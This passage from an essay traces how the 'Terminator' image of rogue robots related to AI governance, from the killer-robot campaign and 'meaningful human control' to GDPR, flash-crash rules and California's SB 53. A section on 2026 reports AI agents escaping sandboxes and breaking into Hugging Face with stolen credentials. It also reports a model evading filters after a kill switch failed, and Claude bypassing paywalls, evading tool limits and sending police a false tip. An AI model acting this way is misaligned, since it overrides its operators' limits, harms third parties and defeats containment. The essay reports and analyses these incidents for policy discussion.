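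British ministers disagreed about how much weight to give the risk. In 2023 Paul Scully, a technology minister, warned against stressing "Terminator-style" risks at the expense of the good that AI could do, according to the BBC's *Technology minister urges caution on AI 'Terminator' warnings*. Several AI companies had said the week before that the technology could threaten human existence, so his remark fits the pattern of meeting warnings about AI with the picture of rogue robots. That November, at the government's AI summit, Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, told Times Radio that losing control of AI was the risk that concerned her most, although it was "much more hypothetical". When the interviewer called this the Terminator scenario, Donelan replied that it was one possible outcome, after several earlier stages, according to LBC's *'Terminator-style' loss of control is biggest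 AI risk, Technology Secretary says*.

None of these politicians is on record as rejecting a particular measure because it sounded like a film. Officials may have done so in private, but the public evidence consists of a few remarks, at least one of which supported taking the risk seriously.

### The case for the Terminator comparison

Some people who worry about AI think their allies should stop apologising for the comparison with *The Terminator*. The pseudonymous writer skluug argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2022 that the comparison is accurate. On this view, the concern is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Both ideas are in the film, which is why the film makes sense to audiences.

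Skynet does not hate anyone, as skluug points out, so the usual complaint that real AI would not hate anyone does not set the two apart. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back to survive, much as Omohundro expected his chess robot to do. HAL 9000 also attacks its crew after they discuss disconnecting it.

Matthew Yglesias, an American journalist, made a similar case a month later in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He distinguished the androids from Skynet, a military program "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", which is told to deal with threats and decides that all humans are threats. Skynet does its worst damage without robots, by starting a nuclear war. He also thought the Terminator films were realistic about politics, because the heroine cannot end the danger by blowing up one laboratory while rival armed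 forces are racing to build the same thing.

Yglesias and skluug both thought the film could help with publicity. In support, skluug cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who credited two asteroid films with helping efforts to protect the Earth from asteroids. Most people will never read *Superintelligence*, and Yglesias admitted that he had only skimmed it. But neither writer was sure how much public awareness would help solve the problem.

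Writers who try to avoid the picture of AI in *The Terminator* can also make mistakes. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article to explain that an AI disaster would not look like the film. He drew on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and described machines that gain influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that by influence he had also meant control of the military. In avoiding robots with guns, Matthews had left out the part of the scenario most like the film.

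Yglesias and skluug are right about the plot, but Yglesias conceded that people who saw the films once, twenty years ago, mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. Someone who hears "it's like *The Terminator*" may therefore picture exactly the robot that the speaker wants to leave out. A later forum post, *Against most AI risk analogies*, lists skluug's line beside comparisons of AI to engineered viruses, corporations and summoned spirits. With so many comparisons, the audience could come away with very different ideas of the danger.

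### Software agents in the news in 2026

The warnings had a real example from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment, or "sandbox", and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reports that a model reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get in. OpenAI said it was the first incident of its kind. The example didn't depend on whether the agents were sentient, the question on which Ng had based much of his argument.

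OpenAI slowed down twice in the next two months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that on 18 August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

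On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch had failed. This is consistent with Schmidt's view, since people did stop the training, but it shows that a switch is useful only if someone has made sure it works. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

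Anthropic published its own list of incidents on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
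- using services that shorten web addresses to evade the limits of a tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police, who pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", marked the tip as spam, so the human check worked in this case. If they had believed it, detectives might have gone out to question someone. Software would then have caused physical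 action through people, consistent with the argument about bodies.

These incidents support the premise about access to networks much more than the other premises. None of the models got rich or recruited accomplices, and the harm was small. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI ended it for the training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

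Governments also reacted quickly to the incidents. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House ordered AI companies to secure their systems. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the White House now requires them to disclose such cases.

### Whether the agents have replaced the robot

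Some of the coverage still referred to *The Terminator* but left out the robot's body. Kellman and Bahr, writing for the Associated Press, opened by remarking that James Cameron had warned everyone, and reported that 22 July had become known as "Skynet Day". They also compared the agents to HAL 9000 and to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open a door. In Turkey, Hürriyet Daily News ran the story under the headline *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*. The comparison was to the program that starts the war, as Yglesias had recommended four years earlier. It made the incident sound serious, whereas people who ridicule AI warnings use the same film to make them sound silly.

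The pictures have changed as well. The Week asked "Have we lost control?" in *Rogue AI* (2026), which carried the OpenAI logo, and Fortune illustrated the false murder tip with Anthropic's website on a computer screen. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) uses the hack as its leading example of what could go wrong with AI. But the old fear of a machine that wakes up and rebels has outlasted the pictures of metal skeletons, as The Week's subtitle, "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own", shows.

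A few articles are weak evidence of what the public imagines. The nine-country survey on military AI ended in March, before these events. A story that fills the news for a summer may also be forgotten sooner than a film people have watched for forty years.

There is at least one clear example of the change among officials. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the British minister for AI. Without mentioning robots or films, she described the Hugging Face break-in in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal requirements.

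## What the killer-robot debate passed on to the governance of software

By September 2026 Chi Onwurah could question a minister about escaped software agents without mentioning robots. Some of the ideas now used to govern software may still have come from the campaign against killer robots, which could have passed on a principle, experienced people, a model for protest by technology workers, or new UN bodies. The useful evidence for such a link is a document on software that cites the campaign, or a person who worked on both subjects.

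### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" is the most promising candidate for something the killer-robot debate passed on to the governance of software. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the phrase to a British group called Article 36. The group helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and its staff belonged to Sharkey's committee.

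A British defence minister had promised in March 2013 that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), welcomed the promise the next month but asked the government to spell out what counted as human control. A human always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, the group argued, and that alone is not enough. The Ministry of Defence had itself written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Article 36 therefore wanted control over each individual attack, with at least three conditions:

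- **Information:** the people responsible know enough about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object has come up as a target.
- **Action:** a human takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36 (2015) told British MPs in a briefing that control had to mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

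These conditions apply to any attack, whatever the weapon. Lavender falls outside the CCW's definition of an autonomous weapon, but an officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds, without knowing why the software chose it, still fails the first condition. So from the month it launched, the campaign had a principle that suited targeting software, but used it to argue for a treaty on weapons.

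The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Heyns told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that humans should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to International Business Times UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. The researchers' open letter of 2015 used the full phrase.

### From weapons to civilian software

Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology extended the idea of meaningful human control beyond weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what such control meant. They based theirs on a view from the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes explain them, provided they have the right kind of rational control. They then asked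 what it would take for people to have such control over something a machine does.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" (2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. "Tracing" requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate it.

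A benefits office might use fraud-detection software that flags anyone who has moved house three times. The office wants to stop fraud without cutting off honest claimants, and moving house is no reason to stop anyone's payments, so the system would fail the tracking condition. If the programmer blames the data, the caseworker blames the program, and neither could have known how the system would behave, the system would also fail the tracing condition.

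Neither condition requires a human to approve every decision, whereas Article 36 had wanted a human to approve every attack. This makes the theory more permissive, but also easier to apply to a self-driving car, whose passenger cannot approve each use of the brakes.

Van den Hoven is the documented link to civilian policy. He was rapporteur for the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), which the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a body of independent advisers to the European Commission, completed nine days after his article appeared. The group wrote that meaningful human control "was first suggested for constraining the development and utilisation of future weapon systems", and cited Article 36. It also observed that the software in autonomous weapons was not very different from that in many civilian systems. It then discussed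 programs that trade shares, answer customers' calls and make suggestions to users, and argued that human dignity requires "meaningful human intervention" in matters that concern people.

The route from that advice to binding law is harder to follow. In December 2018 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence included "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" among ten requirements in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, write that lawyers had long discussed human oversight in connection with autonomous weapons, and that the discussion widened when the EU moved to require it for high-risk civilian systems.

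But Corrêa and her colleagues describe other sources, including concern for people's right to determine their own lives and European court rulings that linked human intervention to fairness. European data protection law had restricted fully automated decisions eighteen years before Article 36 coined its phrase. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports advice that companies look to the current version of that law for guidance on oversight, since it already requires human involvement to be meaningful.

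The EU AI Act also requires less than the campaigners wanted. Under *Article 14*, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The duty starts in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The international lawyer Thomas Burri examined the 2021 proposal in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* and found that it treated oversight as a matter of procedure. It did not require the "human control" that diplomats were discussing in Geneva. Under the Act alone, nobody has to approve a program's decision to reject a job applicant. European lawmakers would probably have required some human oversight without the killer-robot debate, and they left out the stricter version the debate had produced.

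The influence of the weapons debate is clearer among researchers. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term "meaningful human control" originated in arguments over autonomous weapons and is now used in many other contexts. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues extend it to software that makes recommendations to users or decisions about them in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*. Ideas have since moved the other way too. Kaja Kowalczewska finds that the AI Act's risk-based approach is entering discussions of military AI.

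### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Some people who want controls on autonomous weapons would now drop the phrase "meaningful human control". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, calls the word "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate. To people who want a total ban, it implies that a person pulls the trigger, while others think an engineer who writes the targeting code years earlier exercises some of the control. He thinks a dozen years of argument have left the word with less meaning than it had at the start.

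He also complains that the phrase is too passive. An army could satisfy it with a chain of command and an off switch that nobody touches. He proposes "mindful" human control, in which the person using the system is attentive and aware of their own biases. The weapon's interface might make an officer check a second source for civilians near the target before approving an attack. He wants to apply this standard to all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. Drinkall, who ran the simulated crises with language models, has proposed "meaningful human deliberation" for similar reasons.

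Holland Michel is right that a human can have every means of control and never use it. His replacement would be hard to enforce, though. An investigator can find out what was on an officer's screen and for how long, but not easily whether the officer's mind was wandering. It is easier to verify whether the officer checked a second source, as Holland Michel wants, and that requirement fits under Article 36's condition about information. He concedes that it may be too late to change the word and suggests using mindfulness as a test of whether control is meaningful.

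There is also a case for keeping the phrase. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a UN disarmament researcher's view that "control" is more precise than being in the "loop" and more active than "judgment", while "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of the control. The alternatives governments prefer are at least as vague. The United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain chose "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. The CCW's definition of September 2026 mentions only "intervention". Any of these terms would let a government keep its options open, so a better adjective would probably not have produced a treaty.

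The vagueness of "meaningful human control" also helped the phrase spread beyond weapons policy. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a legal study, calls it a key frame of reference for the problems of military AI but finds it indeterminate and hard to put into practice. A precise rule about missiles would have been more useful to a naval officer, but a benefits office would have had little use for it.

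### From the weapons letters to the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the best-known open letters against autonomous weapons, published one about software. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

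Many of the signatories were familiar too. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the 2015 weapons letter, and both signed in 2023. So did Russell, the expert adviser on *Slaughterbots*. At first sight, people who had learned to campaign against robots seemed to have turned their campaigning to large language models.

The dates suggest that the general debate about AI developed alongside the weapons debate rather than from it. In May 2014, the month of the first expert meeting in Geneva, Russell joined the physicist Stephen Hawking and two others in a newspaper article that asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. The film *Transcendence*, about a scientist whose mind moves into a computer, prompted the article. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial", which Burri counts among the starting points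 of AI ethics in general. The weapons letter followed six months later.

So the institute was already worried about advanced AI, and already using open letters, before it campaigned on weapons. Its 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 included both avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons and placing strict controls on AI that could improve itself. The weapons work may have given the institute more contacts and a better sense of what newspapers would print, but this sequence doesn't show that it needed the weapons campaign to write the 2023 letter.

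Walsh is a clearer example of carrying concern about weapons over to software. After organising the company founders' letter of 2017, he signed the academics' letter against Google's work on Project Maven. So did Sharkey and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who later signed the pause letter. But all three were AI researchers who might have objected to Maven even if they had never worked on a weapons treaty.

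### The protest at Google

The protest against Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for analysing drone video, started inside Google. By 5 April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter against the contract, according to Android Authority's *Thousands of Google employees ask company to drop military AI project* (2018). They warned that the project would make it harder for Google to keep the public's trust.

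The robot arms-control network joined about six weeks later. The New School's *Media Studies’ Peter Asaro Urges Google to Withdraw from Controversial Pentagon Contract* identifies Peter Asaro, a co-founder and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, as the drafter of the academics' letter. According to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, his co-authors were Suchman, who had also testified at the UN on autonomous weapons, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. Irani also recruited signatories, including Casilli (2018), who says in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* that he signed at her invitation.

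The number of academics who signed ICRAC's letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, grew quickly from more than 90 to nearly 300 by the time The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported on it, and to 1,179 by late June. The academics wrote "in solidarity with the 3100+ Google employees", so the employees had acted first.

Much of what they added was about data. They feared Google might combine what it knew about people's everyday lives with military surveillance. They also objected to strikes on people whose behaviour merely looked suspicious on long-range video, and argued that more accurate image analysis would not solve this problem. They connected Maven to the weapons campaign by asking Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

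*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino 2018) attributes Google's decision not to renew the contract to the internal protest. By then, about 4,000 employees had signed the protest letter and about a dozen had resigned, and Google could not easily replace such engineers. The academics' support may have added to the embarrassment, but the staff had far more power over the company.

Google gave up the project, and on 7 June 2018 it published principles for its work on AI. It promised not to develop AI for weapons but said it would keep working with the military, and it remained free to sell armed forces other kinds of software. The academics had asked for more, including a commitment not to develop any military technology. Google removed the promise about weapons in February 2025, five months before it won its Pentagon contract.

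Trade unions are another link between robots and software. Burri lists ten principles for ethical AI that UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, published in 2017. They deal mainly with work, and call for unbiased AI and support for people who lose their jobs. But the ninth rejects giving responsibility to robots, and the tenth calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. The unions had evidently followed the robot debate, though the weapons ban does not show that the debate inspired the other nine principles.

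### The UN's separate bodies

The UN has set up several bodies on AI since the Geneva talks began. The first was the centre for AI and robotics that UNICRI, its crime research institute, opened in The Hague. Although its name includes robotics, the centre has worked on crime and policing. In *Towards a responsible innovation*, a report with Interpol, UNICRI discussed the EU's efforts to keep civilian AI ethical. The centre has considered both robots and software, but this is not evidence that the weapons talks led to its creation.

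The two bodies that the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025 would have been a more obvious place for the UN to extend its work on killer robots to AI in general. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve three-year terms and must assess the evidence on AI every year. They report to the General Assembly and to the other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, as Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus now the real work begins* explains.

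Governments excluded military AI from both bodies in stages, first in successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) and then in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Version | Treatment of military AI |
|---|---|
| Second revision, June 2025 (United Nations) | Mentions the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement |
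| Third revision, 24 June 2025 (United Nations) | Says that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI |
| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 (United Nations) | Limits the resolution and all activities of the panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain |
| Final text, August 2025 (UN General Assembly) | Keeps the limit of the fourth revision |

The change from the third revision to the fourth limits what the panel's experts can study. A resolution that only focused on civilian AI might have let them study military uses when these seemed relevant, but the final wording forbids it. For example, the panel can assess how reliable a large language model is, but not what happens when an army uses the same model to suggest targets.

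The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee handles military AI on a separate track, which produced the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024). This track is much more likely to have grown out of the killer-robot talks, because many of the same governments and arms-control diplomats take part. It covers software as well as weapons, but only for military use.

Burri saw a similar separation in the 2010s. In his account, engineers, companies and civil society wrote principles for AI in general while the talks in Geneva concentrated on weapons with bodies. He thinks this focus kept AI "out of the limelight in Geneva for a long time" and left international lawyers preoccupied with an exotic special case. Burri helped to write one of the engineers' documents, so he may give that side more credit than others would. But the exclusion of 2025 fits his account better than the idea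 that the governance of software grew out of the killer-robot debate.

Secretary-General António Guterres is one of the few people who speak for the UN on both subjects. In early July 2026, the week he presented a UN report on AI, he called again for a ban on "killer robots". That probably reminded people looking for news about AI that the weapons talks existed, but it did not give the scientific panel any authority to discuss them.

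### Whether fear leads to oversight

The broadest argument that the robot picture helped is that it frightened people, and frightened people demand rules. Kritski and Almeida (2026) make a version of this argument in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, drawing on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people agree more easily on the evils they must avoid than on the good they hope to achieve. They write that fear of nuclear war built support for arms control, and that pressure from scientists and governments led to the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. Concern about autonomous military AI could likewise "create the political conditions" for oversight and cooperation.

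Kritski and Almeida recommend fear of people who use AI to attack hospitals, banks and power grids, and of officers who rely on machines to interpret a battlefield. They reject the fantasy of machines that decide to exterminate humanity. The fear they recommend is therefore compatible with rules for software. They are also encouraged that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026.

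Their historical examples, however, don't account for how much armed forces wanted the weapons. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use, so fear of them met less resistance. Armed forces want autonomous weapons and are already using them. After more than a decade of warnings there is, as Kritski and Almeida acknowledge, "still no global control" over them.

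Fear might have led to other rules even without a treaty. The voluntary principles on military AI could be one result, since governments that would not accept a ban may have wanted to show that they were doing something, though none is on record as giving that reason. The public's fear of killer robots seems not to spread beyond the weapons, judging by the nine-country survey of early 2026.

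## Whether other causes explain the timing better

Governments wrote several rules for software while the robot picture was popular, which suggests that the picture did not keep them from dealing with software. European law has restricted decisions made by computers since 1995, and American regulators acted within weeks after a trading program helped disrupt the stock market in 2010. UN expert talks on cyber security began in 2004, ten years before the first meeting on killer robots.

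The picture of rogue robots may be one reason rules for advanced AI models and software agents came much later. But capable agents barely existed before about 2025, and some powerful governments and companies did not want rules.

### The right not to be judged by a computer

*The Terminator* was eleven years old when the EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces one of its articles to a French law of 1978 and finds that very few countries had anything similar before the directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that met four conditions:

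1. A person or a program makes a decision about someone.
2. The decision has legal effects or affects that person significantly.
3. It rests solely on automated processing of data.
4. The processing is meant to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

If a bank's program turned down a loan application, for example, the applicant could object and ask for the logic behind the decision. The bank then had to review its criteria, but it did not have to change them.

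The European Commission's reasons resemble today's complaints about targeting software. It worried that officials might give a computer's result too much weight because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their responsibilities. Bygrave therefore reads "solely" to include decisions that a person formally makes but nobody actively assesses. On that reading, an officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds might not count as having made the decision. The directive did not apply to defence, but its drafters had considered rubber-stamping, which the CCW's 2026 definition has no test for.

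The EU replaced the directive in April 2016, the month of the third meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) keeps the right but allows fully automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. European lawmakers had worked on the regulation for years while newspapers were writing about killer robots.

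### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the agency that regulates futures, recalled in *Crash Cart* that one firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, official investigators found that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even while prices were collapsing. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about this kind of accident, in which a program does exactly what its user told it to do.

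On 10 June, 35 days later, the SEC (2010), the American stock market regulator, approved new "circuit breakers". If a large company's share price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading the share for five minutes. The pause would give people time to notice that a price made no sense.

In November the regulator adopted a second rule, for brokers who connect their customers to an exchange. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5* requires these brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes, and requires each firm's chief executive to certify the controls every year. The rule ended "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached the exchange without passing through a broker's checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) dates the proposal to January, so the regulator had recognized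 the danger more than three months before the crash.

Later European rules went further. They require trading firms to test that their programs do not behave in unintended ways, limit in advance how much a program can trade, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. A program that repeats a trading strategy too many times must shut down until a designated staff member turns it back on. AI companies were still building comparable switches for their models in 2026.

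### Cyber security talks at the UN

Russia first proposed a UN resolution on information security in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office, lists what followed. Fifteen experts began work in 2004 but could not agree on a report. A later group agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace, and another agreed in 2015 on a longer set of norms. The next group failed to reach agreement in 2017.

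The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms". For example, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through computer networks in breach of international law, or knowingly let attackers operate from their territory. They should also try to stop harmful software tools from spreading and encourage people to report security flaws.

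The UN talks on cyber security are the most useful comparison with the CCW, because governments held them in much the same way but no film had given the public as vivid a picture of the subject as the Terminator. They took eleven years to get from the first expert group to the eleven norms, while the CCW talks on autonomous weapons produced eleven non-binding principles in five. Neither process has led to a treaty. A permanent UN body on cyber security held its first substantive session in July 2026, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states still disagree about whether they need binding rules. As in the CCW, any one state can block a decision. UN talks on a dangerous technology can evidently stay slow and voluntary even when the public has no such picture of it.

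The cyber norms would have done little about the software agents of 2026. They tell states how to behave, and EU Cyber Direct describes them as written for "human-directed conduct". No government ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and it's hard to see how one could have knowingly allowed it. The working group that preceded the permanent body had no mandate to discuss AI. The permanent body may take up the subject, and its chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

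### Whether any of these rules dealt with loss of control

This history is consistent with the claim that the robot picture caused a delay. Privacy lawyers, market regulators and security diplomats treated software as a tool that people might use carelessly or maliciously. None of them was writing rules for programs that work against their own operators. They may also have been free to do their work because hardly anyone called their subject AI, so journalists did not illustrate it with pictures of the Terminator.

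This defence makes the claim much narrower. The claim is now that robots drew governments away only from software that people thought of as AI and that might escape human control, rather than from software in general. This is harder to refute, partly because there were so few such systems to regulate.

The trading rules are the hardest case for this explanation. A program that keeps selling into a collapsing market is out of control in the ordinary sense. The remedies were limits set in advance, tests for unintended behaviour and a way to stop everything quickly, and safety researchers want much the same for software agents. But a trading program of 2010 would not try to copy itself to another computer or get around a restriction to finish its task. A regulator who wrote rules against such behaviour then would have been addressing a hypothetical case, like the chess robot Omohundro imagined.

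### How recent capable agents are

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a model can work on software without help. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the research, GPT-2 (2019) could manage tasks that take a person two seconds, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) reached 50 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours.

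That is about a fourteenfold increase in a year, although the comparison is rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the group expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post based on the group's data, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A system that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable, and software tasks are easier to check than most work.

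No threshold marks when an agent can act alone "at length", but no agent before 2025 could do close to a day's work, and a program that loses track of its task after a few minutes has little chance to do much harm by itself. The table therefore counts from both the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT | Time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
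|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for new general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 5 months |
| California's governor signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 2 years 10 months | 7 months |
| SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 3 years 1 month | 10 months |

SB 53 applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they must publish a safety framework and transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law also sets up a way to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of such models, and notes that New York was still weighing its own.

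Neither the European duties nor SB 53 is mainly about agents, but three years is not a long delay between a new kind of product and a law that applies to it. The EU replaced its product liability directive eight years after the European Parliament began work on liability for robots. Governments can move faster when something has gone wrong. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by October the White House had ordered AI companies to secure their systems.

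Capability explains the late arrival of rules for agents better than the robot picture does, but not fully, because lawmakers sometimes act before a technology is common. The directive covered fully automated decisions, and five years later, in 2000, Bygrave wrote that these still seemed far from widespread. Diplomats in Geneva spent years discussing autonomous weapons that most of them believed did not exist. They could in principle have discussed software agents before those existed too.

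The weapon was a much shorter step from existing machines than the assistant was, regardless of what films people had seen. In 2014, armed forces already had drones with human pilots, so a drone without one was easy to imagine. Nobody was selling an assistant that could almost run a business by itself. The difference may still be that people could imagine the weapon more easily, as the claim about the robot picture would predict, but existing drones could explain why.

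AI's capability also does not explain the six years between the start of Project Maven and the first summit on military AI as a whole, because armed forces were already using targeting software during that time.

### What armies and companies wanted

Armed forces had good reason to avoid rules on software that helped them fight. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) observe that policymakers may resist regulating military AI unilaterally for fear of losing a strategic advantage. They also point out that because nobody knows how much the technology will matter in a war, governments have a reason to overestimate it rather than risk investing too little. A government that thinks this way will avoid binding limits on both drones and targeting software.

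This would explain why there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. The picture of rogue robots cannot explain it, because if fear of robots had driven policy, robots should have ended up with strict rules.

Interests may also have affected how governments define the weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise one influential definition, which covers only weapons that can expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Hardly any weapon in service would meet it. They propose two tests instead. Machine learning must be necessary for the system to work and must bring its own risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. The system must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice.

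One proposal lists Lavender and Maven as military AI systems alongside the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. Its two-sentence definition shows that software without a body can be included. The proposal came too late to have influenced the early talks in Geneva, where several governments wanted a narrow definition anyway.

Evidence about companies' influence comes mostly from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, in 2024 "amidst industry opposition", according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which the same article describes as a pared-back successor. His office titled its announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), presenting a safety law as a benefit to the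 industry.

Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047, and later signed SB 53. His voters had seen the same films both times, so the robot picture cannot explain the difference. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 might explain it, but this is only one case, and a veto amid industry opposition does not prove that the opposition caused it. Newsom could have agreed with the critics on the merits, and by the time he signed SB 53 he also had a state working group's report on AI policy.

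Lobbying explains the content of the law better than its timing. SB 1047 reached the governor less than two years after ChatGPT came out, so California's legislators took up advanced software quickly. If companies delayed a law, they did so after legislators had begun working on the subject.

National security exemptions explain another part of the pattern. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has a similar limit.

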